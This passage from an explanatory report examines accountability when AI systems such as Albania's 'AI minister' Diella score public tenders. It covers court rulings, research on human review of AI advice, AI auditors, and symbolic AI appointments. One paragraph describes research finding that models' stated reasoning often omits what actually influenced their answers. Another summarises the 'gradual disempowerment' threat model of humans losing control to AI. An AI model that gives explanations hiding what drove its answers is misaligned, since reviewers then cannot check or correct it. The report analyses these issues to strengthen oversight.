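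Other evidence gives less reason to think that people use machines to avoid blame. The students in Feier and colleagues' experiment delegated to the algorithm 56% of the time and to another student 46% of the time, a difference that was not significant. Their decision depended mainly on how many puzzles they thought they had got wrong. Poznań University of Economics and Business' *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability* describes research in which marketing managers felt more responsible for ethically questionable decisions when AI was involved. But neither group faced an election or a parliamentary inquiry, and in Zurich the threat of punishment made delegation popular.

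## Keeping a named human answerable

Delegating to a machine protects officials only if the rules allow it. An employer already pays for damage that a delivery driver causes at work, even if the employer was not present. Similarly, a legislature can make a named person answer for whatever an AI does, and a court can often reach the same result under existing law. On this view, a machine's title of minister matters little, because responsibility falls on whoever the rule names. Albania's decree is such a rule, and it names Rama.

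### Air Canada's chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot said that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page said they could not, and the airline refused a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

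Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called the argument remarkable and rejected it, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay Moffatt CA$812.02, including interest and fees.

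The same reasoning would apply to a ministry whose chatbot gives a bidder the wrong deadline. It would be less useful to a firm that lost because an AI gave it 70 quality points instead of 80. Moffatt's claim depended on a false statement that a customer had reasonably relied on, whereas a score is a judgement. The tribunal also made the company pay without asking which of its employees had been careless. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal did not decide whether an operator is liable when it shows that it took care and the system still went wrong.

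In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue for giving some AI systems the kind of status that Rivers refused to recognise. They compare these systems to ships. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, which helps when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Similarly, a court could seize an AI's operating funds or shut down its software. Their main example is an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died.

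This treatment suits an AI minister poorly because the minister's operator is easy to find. Arresting a ship also works because the owner loses something valuable. Rama would not lose money or his office if a court seized Diella's budget or shut Diella down. Taxpayers would lose the money in the first case, and hospitals might have to wait for supplies in the second.

### When a score counts as a decision

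A government could try to avoid these rules by calling the AI's output advice. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar defence in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates how likely people are to repay loans. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the decisions.

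EU data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score from SCHUFA, a credit agency, was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

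Such a decision is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Those safeguards include the right to have a human intervene, to give one's own view and to contest the result. The ruling suggests that if officials in a procurement ministry almost always follow an AI's score, their signature does not make the decision a human one.

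The ruling does not say how often is too often. It also concerned two separate organisations, so a ministry that runs its own AI could argue that it already has the information to explain the score. A bigger problem for procurement is that only natural persons have this right, and most bidders are companies. A self-employed electrician might be able to use it, but a construction firm would have to rely on procurement law. Albania is only a candidate for EU membership, so the CJEU's rulings do not bind it directly, though it is supposed to align its laws with the EU's.

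In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet considered her a bad risk. Yet the information the agency gave her suggested her credit was very good. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complicated formula would not meet that requirement, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result could.

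An authority could explain a tender decision in the same way. In the earlier example with equal weights for price and quality, firm A lost to firm B by 85 points to 86. The authority could tell A that it would have won with three more points for quality. This explanation is clear and easy to check, but A would still not know why the AI gave it 70 points for quality.

The court held that an operator who claims the answer is a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or a judge, who decides how much the person may see. A country may not exempt all trade secrets from disclosure in advance. This could also be a good model for tenders, where a rival's bid may contain real secrets.

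### The Italian rulings on official acts

Italian judges have applied similar ideas to the state. After a school reform in 2015, the authorities used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts. The regional court for Lazio held that an algorithm could never provide the procedural guarantees citizens are entitled to. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, disagreed and accepted full automation for standardised procedures that rely on verifiable facts and involve no discretion.

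Italy set three conditions for algorithmic decisions in December 2019, according to *Italy* (Galetta and D'Ancona, 2026). Citizens must be able to learn how the algorithm works, including through access to its source code. The algorithm must not discriminate, and an official must check the result and either validate or refute it. Later legislation adopted these principles, and the public contracts code encourages authorities to automate the evaluation of tenders where possible. An Italian authority can therefore use AI to evaluate bids without appointing the AI as a minister.

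A June 2025 ruling addressed a problem close to that of the accountability shield. Private parties had asked to see another business's file on regional farm subsidies. The authority replied that a central system calculated the subsidies automatically and that only the body running it could extract the data. *I procedimenti algoritmici e il diritto di accesso agli atti* (Botti, 2026) reports that the Council of State held that an authority could not use computer mechanisms it claimed were unknowable as an excuse. By the same reasoning, a minister who buys a system without securing access to its records would still have to produce them.

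Law 132, which Italy adopted three months later, goes further. The law, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), limits AI in public administration to a supporting role and makes the person with the power to decide solely responsible for the result. This prevents an official from blaming the machine. However, the person who signs the award often didn't choose the criteria. If a minister sets the weights to suit a friend and a civil servant approves the score, making the civil servant solely responsible could shield the minister from blame.

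The courts also distinguish between algorithms that decide and algorithms that only assist. Benelli (2025) quotes a Council of State ruling from the same year that applies the traditional view of computers as office aids to algorithms that merely support human decisions. This gives governments a reason to describe every system as support. In Public Finance's *Machinery of government* (2026), Thomas Erwin of the consultancy EY already calls Diella "a decision support system for humans". The SCHUFA ruling's test is better because it depends on how much people rely on the output, whatever the system's owner calls the system.

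### Legal liability and political accountability

Legal liability differs from political accountability. A court decides whether somebody broke a rule and what penalty or compensation follows, whereas a parliament can ask whether a minister used power well and can remove one who broke no law. The airline's payment to Moffatt settled a legal claim, but nobody at the airline had to explain in public why it had used an unreliable chatbot.

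A prime minister can easily be responsible on paper for decisions he never saw. If Rama spent one minute on each of Albania's 60,000 or so procurements a year, he would need 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks. His name on the decree does not mean he could have noticed a rigged specification, and it does not make him guilty of someone else's crime. Prosecutors would still have to prove what he knew or did.

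Long before AI, governments had to decide when ministers should answer for what their officials did. In 1954 the British agriculture minister, Thomas Dugdale, resigned over his officials' handling of farmland at Crichel Down in Dorset. The home secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, then said that ministers must defend officials who carried out their orders or followed their policy. He said ministers did not have to defend misconduct that they neither knew about nor approved, but they still had to explain to parliament what went wrong and put it right.

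By this standard, Rama would have to answer for deploying the system, choosing its operator, approving its general rules and responding to warnings. He would also have to find out who caused a particular failure, but he would not deserve personal blame for every bad score. This works only if a named official is responsible for each lower-level choice, such as the price limit for a contract or a change to the instructions. Otherwise Rama can truthfully say he did not know about the choice, and nobody else has to answer for it.

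Parliament must also be willing to act. Rama's party has a majority, so its members could accept a poor explanation. Courts and auditors can force the release of records when parliament does not ask for them, but they usually cannot punish a minister for bad judgement.

### What human sign-off requires

An official can adequately answer for an AI's recommendation only if they understand it. Loi and Spielkamp return to their example of the personnel officer who ranks applicants with unsuitable software. If someone challenges the ranking, she can honestly say that she used the recommended tool and had little time, but this answer is inadequate because she doesn't know why the software ranked anyone as it did. Loi and Spielkamp argue that punishing her does not achieve accountability either.

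A reviewer of tenders therefore needs to know the criteria, where in the bid the AI found support for each score, and what mistakes it tends to make. A reviewer who has only the final totals can check the addition but can't assess whether the scores were justified.

The reviewer also needs time. Suppose Albania employed ten reviewers who each worked 1,760 hours a year. For 60,000 procurements, they would have an average of 17.6 minutes each, or 4.4 minutes per step if they had to approve the specification, price limit, examination of bids and evaluation separately. That might be enough to review a purchase of printer paper, but not a contract for a tunnel. Botti warns that the official should not have to redo the whole procedure, since automation would then save no time. A sensible compromise is to check large or unusual contracts thoroughly and a random sample of the rest.

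Officials who can overrule software may rarely do so. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could receive. Counsellors could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Counsellors had little time, and some feared having to justify a change to their superiors, so the low rate does not show that the software was nearly always right.

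Recent experiments tested what people do when they know, or could work out, that an AI's advice is bad. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job applicants, with or without advice from a simulated AI. People who had no AI, or an unbiased one, chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the AI even though they thought its recommendations were poor.

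Expertise offers only limited protection against bad AI advice. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained to use AI. Half saw an LLM's correct advice on six medical cases, and the other half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. Diagnostic accuracy was about 85% in the first group and about 73% in the second. The doctors were free to ignore the advice and had enough medical knowledge to do so.

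Small details of the review task also affect how many AI errors people catch. In Beck, Eckman and colleagues' *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct errors, instead of only marking them, accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI found more of the errors. A procurement form that lets an official approve a score with one click but requires a page of reasons to change it would probably discourage corrections. Requiring written reasons for both approvals and changes would be fairer, though slower.

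The evidence that people defer to machines is mixed. In Dutch experiments published by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in 2023, participants, including civil servants, did not generally follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. The problem may partly be that people defer to advice of any kind.

The share of recommendations that officials change is not a good measure of sign-off by itself, because they can also change correct ones. The share of wrong results after review is:

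Remaining errors = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s

Here e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that reviewers fix, and s is the share of its correct results that they spoil. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of tenders, and reviewers fix 40% of its errors but spoil 2% of its correct results. The remaining error rate is 4.9%, made up of 3% from errors they missed and 1.9% from results they spoiled. The reviewers would change almost 4% of all results but improve accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

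An authority can estimate c by inserting recommendations with known errors and counting how many the reviewers find. Airports test security staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the authority needs to give them more time, better information or fewer cases.

Sign-off is a safeguard if the reviewer can see the evidence, has time to read it, can reject the recommendation without harming their career, and catches a good share of errors planted as a test. Without these conditions, it mainly adds a person to blame. The experiments on bank employees described earlier suggest that this person could receive more blame than someone who shared the work with a human colleague.

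### AI as auditor

An AI can also help fight corruption without deciding anything. It can search thousands of tenders for suspicious patterns and pass the most suspicious tenders to human investigators. In Klitgaard's formula, this raises accountability and leaves discretion unchanged. The official who awards the contract still has to defend the choice, and a mistaken flag wastes some of an investigator's time rather than denying a firm the contract.

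Brazil's Alice is one of the best-known examples. The Office of the Comptroller General (CGU), the federal government's internal audit body, developed it in the mid-2010s, and the Federal Court of Accounts also uses it. Every day Alice scans newly published tender documents, compares them with other government data and emails auditors about possible problems, such as clauses that restrict competition. Auditors can then step in before the state signs a contract.

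In a 2019 preventive audit, CGU auditors examined a federal tender worth about 3 billion reais for school computers. A school in Minas Gerais with 255 pupils was due to receive 30,030 laptops, or nearly 118 per pupil. The education fund that had planned the purchase cancelled it. An AI that only compared bids could have chosen the cheapest honest supplier and still bought laptops the school had no use for.

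The CGU credits preventive audits that used Alice with the suspension or cancellation of tenders worth billions of reais. This shows that auditors act on the warnings, but the total doesn't measure how much money the state saved. An authority may correct and reissue a cancelled tender, and the fault may have been incompetence rather than corruption. A better measure would compare flagged tenders with similar unflagged ones and count how many flags auditors confirmed. Fernanda Odilla's *Bots Against Corruption* (2023), an evaluation of 31 Brazilian initiatives, found that most of the government's tools were closed to public scrutiny. Outsiders therefore have little chance of checking how many false alarms the tools raise or which frauds they miss.

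Ukraine's Dozorro places more of the work outside government. Transparency International Ukraine, an anti-corruption group, launched it in 2016 so that citizens and firms could report problems on Prozorro, the state's electronic procurement system. In 2018 the group added an AI trained on the answers of about 20 experts, who had assessed some 3,500 tenders for signs of wrongdoing. The AI sends suspicious tenders to civil society groups, whose members check them and report any mistakes to the system.

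Transparency International Ukraine reported that in early tests the AI found 26% more tenders with an unjustified winner than the usual methods, 37% more with a groundless disqualification and 298% more with signs of collusion between bidders. These results are promising, especially for collusion, which is hard to see in a single file. But they come from the developers and count suspicions, not proven violations. If experts tend to miss a certain kind of fraud, software that learns from them will probably miss it too.

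Dozorro also depends on what the state publishes. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine allowed many purchases outside the normal competitive system. In January 2023 the journalist Yuriy Nikolov revealed that the defence ministry had agreed to pay 17 hryvnias per egg for soldiers' food, when shops in Kyiv charged about 7. The ministry called the price a technical error, but a deputy minister resigned. Nikolov had obtained the contract himself. The ministry had not published its prices, so no analysis of public tenders could have found this one.

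An AI auditor has weaknesses similar to an AI minister's. Someone chooses which patterns it searches for and how suspicious a tender must be to trigger a warning, and officials can ignore its warnings or turn it off, as some Chinese counties did with Zero Trust. Sending the warnings to several bodies, including some outside government, makes it harder for one official to suppress them.

### Disclosures that would make an AI evaluator checkable

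A government that still wants an AI to evaluate bids can publish enough information for others to find out who caused a bad result. Each disclosure in the table exposes different people.

| Disclosure | What others can check | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration, including the model version and number of runs | Whether the rules favoured one firm | The minister or official who chose the criteria, and the operator |
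| Change log with names, times and reasons | Whether anyone altered the system after seeing the bids | The operator's staff and whoever gave them orders |
| Reasons for each score, with the passages used | Whether the score fits what the bid offers | The official who approved the score |
| Appeal route, with deadlines and a named contact | Whether complaints lead to corrections | The official who signed the award, and a review body that ignores good complaints |
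| Independent test results | Whether hidden text, writing style or the order of bids changes the scores | The operator, the model's developer and the minister who put the system to use |

The authority could keep the detailed instructions secret until after the award, to make it harder for bidders to tailor their documents to the AI. Botti describes a similar compromise in France. In 2020 the Constitutional Council accepted that universities could keep their selection methods secret while considering applicants, but required that people be able to find out the criteria, and how far, if at all, the universities had used algorithms, once admissions were over.

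If the release is delayed, someone could change the instructions first. The operator can guard against this by publishing a digital fingerprint of the configuration before any bids arrive. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the file, but it does not reveal the contents. After the award, anyone can check that the released configuration matches the fingerprint. An independent body should also keep a copy of the change log.

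The AI's stated reasons need a separate check because an LLM can give a convincing explanation that leaves out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models hints that changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. If an AI evaluator says it deducted points for a missing safety plan, a reviewer should add the plan and rerun the evaluation. If the score stays the same, the explanation was probably wrong.

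Sheena Thompson of EY told Public Finance that people cannot see inside a human decision-maker's "black box" either. This is a fair objection to demanding perfect transparency only of AI, especially since auditors can rerun an AI's evaluation but not a committee's.

Appeals also need protection from threats, such as the kidnapping that prosecutors suspect in the AKSHI case. If an independent body could keep investigating after a bidder withdraws, a criminal group would gain less by threatening the bidder. The body would need the original bids and logs from the start so that it did not depend on the bidder or the operator for evidence.

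## Whether symbolic appointments make people readier to cede authority

Rules that make a named person answer for an AI's decisions last only as long as voters and lawmakers insist on them. Some critics fear that appointments like Diella's will weaken that insistence. They argue that once people are used to an AI with a title, even an empty one, a government will find it easier to give AI real authority. This is a claim about cause and effect:

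Effect of the title = chance of a later transfer of authority with the title − chance without it

No country can both make the appointment and not make it, so the evidence has to come from comparisons.

A symbolic appointment could make people readier to cede authority to AI if other governments copied it, citizens got used to hearing software described as a minister, or lawyers treated it as a precedent. A ministry that hands work to an AI might also lose the staff and skills it would need to take the work back, but a ceremonial title does not transfer any work. Tech Policy Press' commentary on Diella argues that even a symbolic post "signals an abdication of accountability". It may well send that signal, but that does not establish that anyone will act on it.

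### The AI adviser in the Emirati cabinet

The United Arab Emirates announced an AI member of its cabinet in June 2025, almost three months before Rama presented Diella. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*, the National Artificial Intelligence System was to be an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also advise a second ministerial council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. The system is meant to analyse their decisions in real time and give technical advice, but the ministers still make the decisions.

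The UAE government expanded AI's role during 2026. In April it announced a plan to use agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, in half of government sectors, services and operations, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*. In May the cabinet approved the first federal services to adopt it, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. In September the cabinet approved 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and regulations and make recommendations. The prime minister said they would work with ministers 24 hours a day, according to Aletihad's *AI adviser to work with ministers 24/7* (2026).

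The title came in January and the larger tasks from April, the order the critics would predict. But in April 2025, before it announced the advisory seat, the government had already approved an AI system to speed up law-making. The country has also had a human minister for AI since 2017. Leaders who want AI throughout the state would probably have granted both the title and the tasks, and the tasks might have come just as soon without the title. The public growing used to AI is also unlikely to explain the pace, because the country's rulers do not depend on voters.

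### Kazakhstan's AI board member

Samruk-Kazyna, the state fund that owns many of Kazakhstan's largest companies, elected an AI system called SKAI to its board on 26 September 2025, 15 days after Rama's announcement. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model and draws on the board's decisions since 2008, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025). The fund introduced SKAI as an independent member "with voting rights" and said it would make governance more transparent.

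Formally, this gives SKAI more power than Diella or the Emirati system, but one vote gives it little influence. The board had six human members that autumn, so SKAI could decide a simple-majority vote only if they split three to three. If all six voted by tossing a coin, this would happen 31% of the time. It should be much rarer on a real board, especially one that the prime minister chairs and whose members are all chosen by the government.

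Later documents describe a more modest role for SKAI than the launch did. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as a member but not as one of the four independent directors. HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft listing document for a Kazakh state railway company, calls SKAI an additional member "on a pilot basis".

SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings after its election, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. Five human members attended all 21 meetings that year. One absence is weak evidence about the software, but it is a reminder that an AI attends a meeting only if somebody arranges it. The attendance table does not show how SKAI voted.

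The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana, a Central Asian news agency, that people would both make the decisions and write SKAI's prompts. He expected their wording to stay hidden as "a kind of corporate quasi–state secret". If he is right, the people who configure SKAI influence the board in a way that nobody outside the fund can check.

### Whether Albania set an example

Polovinko also wondered whether SKAI was partly a nod to Albania's AI minister. The timing is consistent with this, but such a system would have been difficult to build in 15 days, so work on it probably began earlier. News from Albania could still have encouraged the fund to give an existing project a seat.

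There are other explanations for the seat, however. At the beginning of September, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, had announced a three-year digitalisation push, and a human director had left the board the day before SKAI joined. Companies had also experimented with AI in the boardroom for years. Fergana traces the practice to 2014, when the Hong Kong firm Deep Knowledge Ventures gave an algorithm called VITAL a vote on investments. In 2024, Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company appointed a non-voting AI observer.

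One of Samruk-Kazyna's directors runs Masdar, a renewable energy company from Abu Dhabi, so one could argue for an Emirati origin for SKAI as easily as an Albanian one. The only evidence for either is the timing of events and who knows whom.

The Emirates announced their cabinet seat first, so Albania cannot have inspired that announcement. The announcement could have influenced Albania, since Rama's government was still considering an AI-run ministry in August 2025, but the order of events does not prove that it did.

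Rama has promoted Diella abroad, telling the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reported that other governments in the Western Balkans were watching with curiosity and caution. Some saw the appointment as bravado, and others worried that avatars would become scapegoats.

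The most direct imitation came from inside Albania, where a group of IT experts proposed an AI called TirANA for mayor of Tirana in October 2025. Diella seems to have prompted the proposal. Snip, in *Democracy.exe, Albania's AI-Minister experiment*, quotes the experts as saying that the comparison with Diella "arises naturally" but that they wanted to see whether the election commission could register such a candidate.

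### Titles as legal precedents

An appointment would help later ones most if a court or parliament accepted that an AI can hold the office. Albania and Kazakhstan have both avoided the question. Rama's decree kept Diella outside the Council of Ministers, whose members must be human. *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025) reports that only a natural person may be a company director in Kazakhstan. When an association of minority shareholders raised the matter, the fund, Samruk-Kazyna, cited a separate law that lets its sole shareholder elect the board. Ospanov replies that this law settles who chooses the directors, not who is eligible.

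Kazakh directors may not delegate their duties, but SKAI cannot sign a ballot, so a person has to act for it whenever the board votes in writing. The board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by written vote and only five in person, so SKAI must have taken part in at least one written vote. Ospanov advises investors to ask for written guarantees of compensation in case a court overturns a decision because a person acted for SKAI.

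A ruling against the fund would make AI directors harder to appoint. But only a shareholder, or a director who voted against the decision or missed the meeting, can challenge a board decision in this way. The government is the only shareholder, and it chose SKAI. A challenge is therefore unlikely, and after several years lawyers could point to a long list of undisputed decisions. That list would be a weak precedent, since it would show only that nobody sued, but building one is probably the most realistic way for a ceremonial seat to gain legal weight.

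Lawmakers elsewhere have moved to restrict AI instead. An Ohio bill would prevent AI from marrying people or acquiring legal rights, according to an article about Diella in the Saudi newspaper Okaz. Italy's law restricting AI in public administration dates from the same month as Diella's appointment, but it did not begin as a response to her, since the government had sent the bill to parliament in 2024.

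### Surveys on replacing politicians with algorithms

Many Europeans said they were open to AI in government well before Diella existed. In 2019 Spain's IE University surveyed people in France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Spain, Portugal, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. One in four said they would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country, according to *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*. Seventy percent also believed that, without appropriate control, new technologies would do more harm than good in the next decade.

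In May 2021, IE University published a survey that asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about giving seats in parliament to an AI. NBC Washington reported that 51% of the Europeans surveyed were in favour. The university announced that half of Europeans wanted to replace their MPs with robots.

The question was less drastic than the announcement. According to Pérez-Ortiz, in *Will AI replace policymakers?*, it asked about reducing the number of MPs and giving those seats to an algorithm that would have access to the respondent's data "to maximise your interests". Someone who only wanted fewer politicians might have said yes. The wording also included a promise that the algorithm would serve the respondent, which a sceptic would doubt.

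Other answers in the same survey suggest that people were expressing distrust of politicians more than confidence in AI. Only a third of Europeans preferred an algorithm to a civil servant for deciding their welfare payments or approving a visa. These tasks are narrower than legislating, and software already does parts of them, so one might expect people who trusted AI to make laws to trust it with these tasks too.

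National results also changed with the question. In 2019, one in three people in the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom were favourable to AI, which was above the average. In 2021, 56% of the Dutch, 54% of Germans and 69% of Britons opposed giving it seats, according to Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021). Opinion may have moved in two years, but the different wording is a more likely reason. If the 2021 sample was divided equally among the countries, each had about 250 respondents and a margin of error of around six percentage points, so the German result could be an even split.

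In 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies how the public can help govern AI, ran a series of online surveys in dozens of countries and found that people tended to trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But people may trust a chatbot to explain a tax form without wanting it to decide tax policy. Online samples may also overrepresent people who already use chatbots.

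### Perceived corruption and support for algorithms

People may also accept an algorithm because they distrust the official it would replace. Noah Castelo reports in *Perceived Corruption Reduces Algorithm Aversion* that people object less to decisions by algorithms when they believe the human decision-makers are corrupt. This helps explain why Rama's pitch could appeal to Albanians who had watched former ministers go on trial.

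Corruption also makes the effect of a title harder to measure, because it gives a government a reason to appoint an AI minister and citizens a reason to welcome AI. A country with such a minister could therefore have unusually high support for algorithms even if the appointment changed nobody's mind. The allegations against the agency that built Diella could instead lower support.

No pollster seems to have published a survey of Albanians about Diella. The Lowy Institute gives an observer's impression that many Albanians abroad were proud, while people at home, particularly in rural areas with poor internet access, found the experiment remote from their lives. If this is right, the people who would have to get used to an AI in office have had little contact with Diella.

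### Votes and ridicule

AI candidates have done badly in elections. Andrew Gray, who promised to use the opinion-gathering software Polis to become a "superhuman Member of Parliament", stood in the north of England in 2023. He won 99 of about 36,000 votes, or 0.3%, according to Kayser-Bril. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. He won 327 of about 11,500 votes, or 2.8%. Matsuda did better in Tama in 2018, with around 4,000 votes, or about 9%, but there were only three candidates.

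These results are weak evidence that voters reject AI. Independent candidates with little money usually do badly, so a fair comparison would be with similar candidates who did not mention AI. Governments also appoint AI office-holders without asking voters, so an appointment can go ahead if people merely tolerate it. Albanians did not vote for Diella, which Rama presented four months after the election.

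Earlier appointments did not give the AI more power either. Kayser-Bril writes that the Romanian prime minister's live conversation with his adviser Ion turned out to have been staged, and that Ion's website stopped responding in early 2025. SAM, the New Zealand chatbot, stopped posting on social media in 2018, more than two years before the election it was supposed to contest. If empty titles reliably led to real authority, some of these projects should have gained power.

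Ridicule and scandal may make people warier of giving authority to AI. Albania's opposition shouted Diella down in parliament, and satirists made up a story about its arrest. If a government later proposes a sensible AI tool for auditing tenders, voters may associate it with an avatar that Rama described as pregnant. But people can also stop mocking a technology as they get used to it, as they have with many that they first treated as toys. Nobody has measured which reaction is stronger in Albania.

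### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues more broadly that humanity could lose control of its future through many small steps that each seem reasonable, without any AI seizing power.

The argument is that institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections and partly because they depend on those people. A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight in its army, and if it treats them badly enough, it risks strikes, desertion or revolt. A company needs workers and customers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, both depend less on people and have less reason to consider their wishes.

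Competition makes it hard to stop replacing people with AI. A ministry that keeps slower human staff may look wasteful beside one that automates, and a country that holds back may fear falling behind its rivals. Changes in one area also affect others. Companies that earn most of their money from AI can lobby for laws that favour automation, while AI systems that produce much of the news and entertainment influence what voters think of those laws. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could eventually lose the power to reverse the process.

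Critics of this argument can object that people who no longer do most of the work may still vote, own property and command the police, which could be enough to keep governments responsive. Regulators can also require human decisions even where machines are cheaper, as Italy has done. The argument is strongest where a state listens to its citizens mainly because it needs their labour or taxes.

In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence when AI takes over their work, which can happen without any announcement. A purely ceremonial minister fits this argument poorly. Diella's title did not make the Albanian state less dependent on anybody, since officials continued to evaluate the bids. The title could still contribute by making government by software seem normal, which would lower resistance to later steps. But that is the same claim about habituation, and the wider argument provides no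 evidence for it.

Rama's procurement plan of November 2026 is a better fit than the appointment. If Diella eventually takes over the work the plan describes, the state will need fewer of the procurement officials who might refuse an improper order. The Emirati plan to automate half of government operations would go much further. Both plans could go ahead without an AI in cabinet.

### Automation without a title

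Some of the largest transfers of authority to software involved no avatar or title. Governments presented the Dutch risk model, Australia's Robodebt and the Polish software for sorting unemployed people as ordinary administration, though all three affected citizens' lives. A state can therefore hand decisions to machines without making a symbolic appointment. Diella might even distract journalists and members of parliament from automation elsewhere in the Albanian state. In *Albania's AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) examines the country's wider use of AI, and asks who is in charge when algorithms influence decisions and whether surveillance is growing without oversight.

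A symbolic appointment could also increase scrutiny of a government's use of AI. Diella's appointment drew foreign reporters and constitutional lawyers to Albania's digital agency, and few people abroad would otherwise have asked which company's model answers questions on e-Albania. Showing that Diella acts as a distraction would require evidence that scrutiny of other systems fell after the appointment, or rose less than in comparable countries.

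Quietly automating work is also more likely than giving an AI a title to cause a loss of skills. Suppose a ministry with 20 bid evaluators gives their work to an AI and stops hiring. If 10% of the remaining evaluators leave each year, about 12 will be left after five years and seven after ten, and they will be out of practice. If voters then demanded human evaluation again, the ministry could not restore it quickly.

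Some evidence from medicine suggests that people's skills can decline when they work alongside AI. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The patients in the two periods may have differed, so the AI may not have caused the whole decline. A ministry could limit a similar loss by having its staff evaluate a random share of tenders without AI, which would also let it compare human scores with the AI's.

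### Evidence that would show an effect

A survey experiment could test fairly cheaply whether symbolic appointments get people used to ceding authority to AI. Researchers could describe the same procurement software to everyone but tell a random half that it is a minister. They would then ask whether AI should decide welfare claims or court cases, and repeat the question some months later, because a reaction to one news story may fade. They would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 55%. A third group could read about both the ministerial title and the AKSHI investigation, to show whether scandal reverses the effect.

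An experiment like this would measure what people say, not what governments do. To study the appointment itself, researchers could compare the change in support in Albania with the change in a similar country:

Effect = (Albania after − Albania before) − (other country after − other country before)

Suppose support for decisions by AI rose from 30% to 38% in Albania after the appointment and from 28% to 33% in North Macedonia. Subtracting North Macedonia's 5-point rise, which growing everyday use of chatbots could have caused, from Albania's 8-point rise gives an estimated effect of 3 percentage points. The method assumes that support would have risen equally in both countries without the appointment. The estimate would be too low if news of Diella had also raised support in North Macedonia, which has a large Albanian-speaking population.

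Documents would be the best evidence that governments had imitated Diella's appointment. A cabinet paper that cites Diella as a reason for an appointment would be much stronger evidence than two announcements in the same month, particularly if drafts from before September 2025 did not mention the appointment. Interviews with the officials responsible could also help, though the officials may prefer to present the idea as their own.

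Researchers would struggle to reconstruct what Albanians thought before September 2025. They could still survey Albanians and their neighbours before the second avatar, Gjoni, begins handling tenders, and repeat the questions afterwards.
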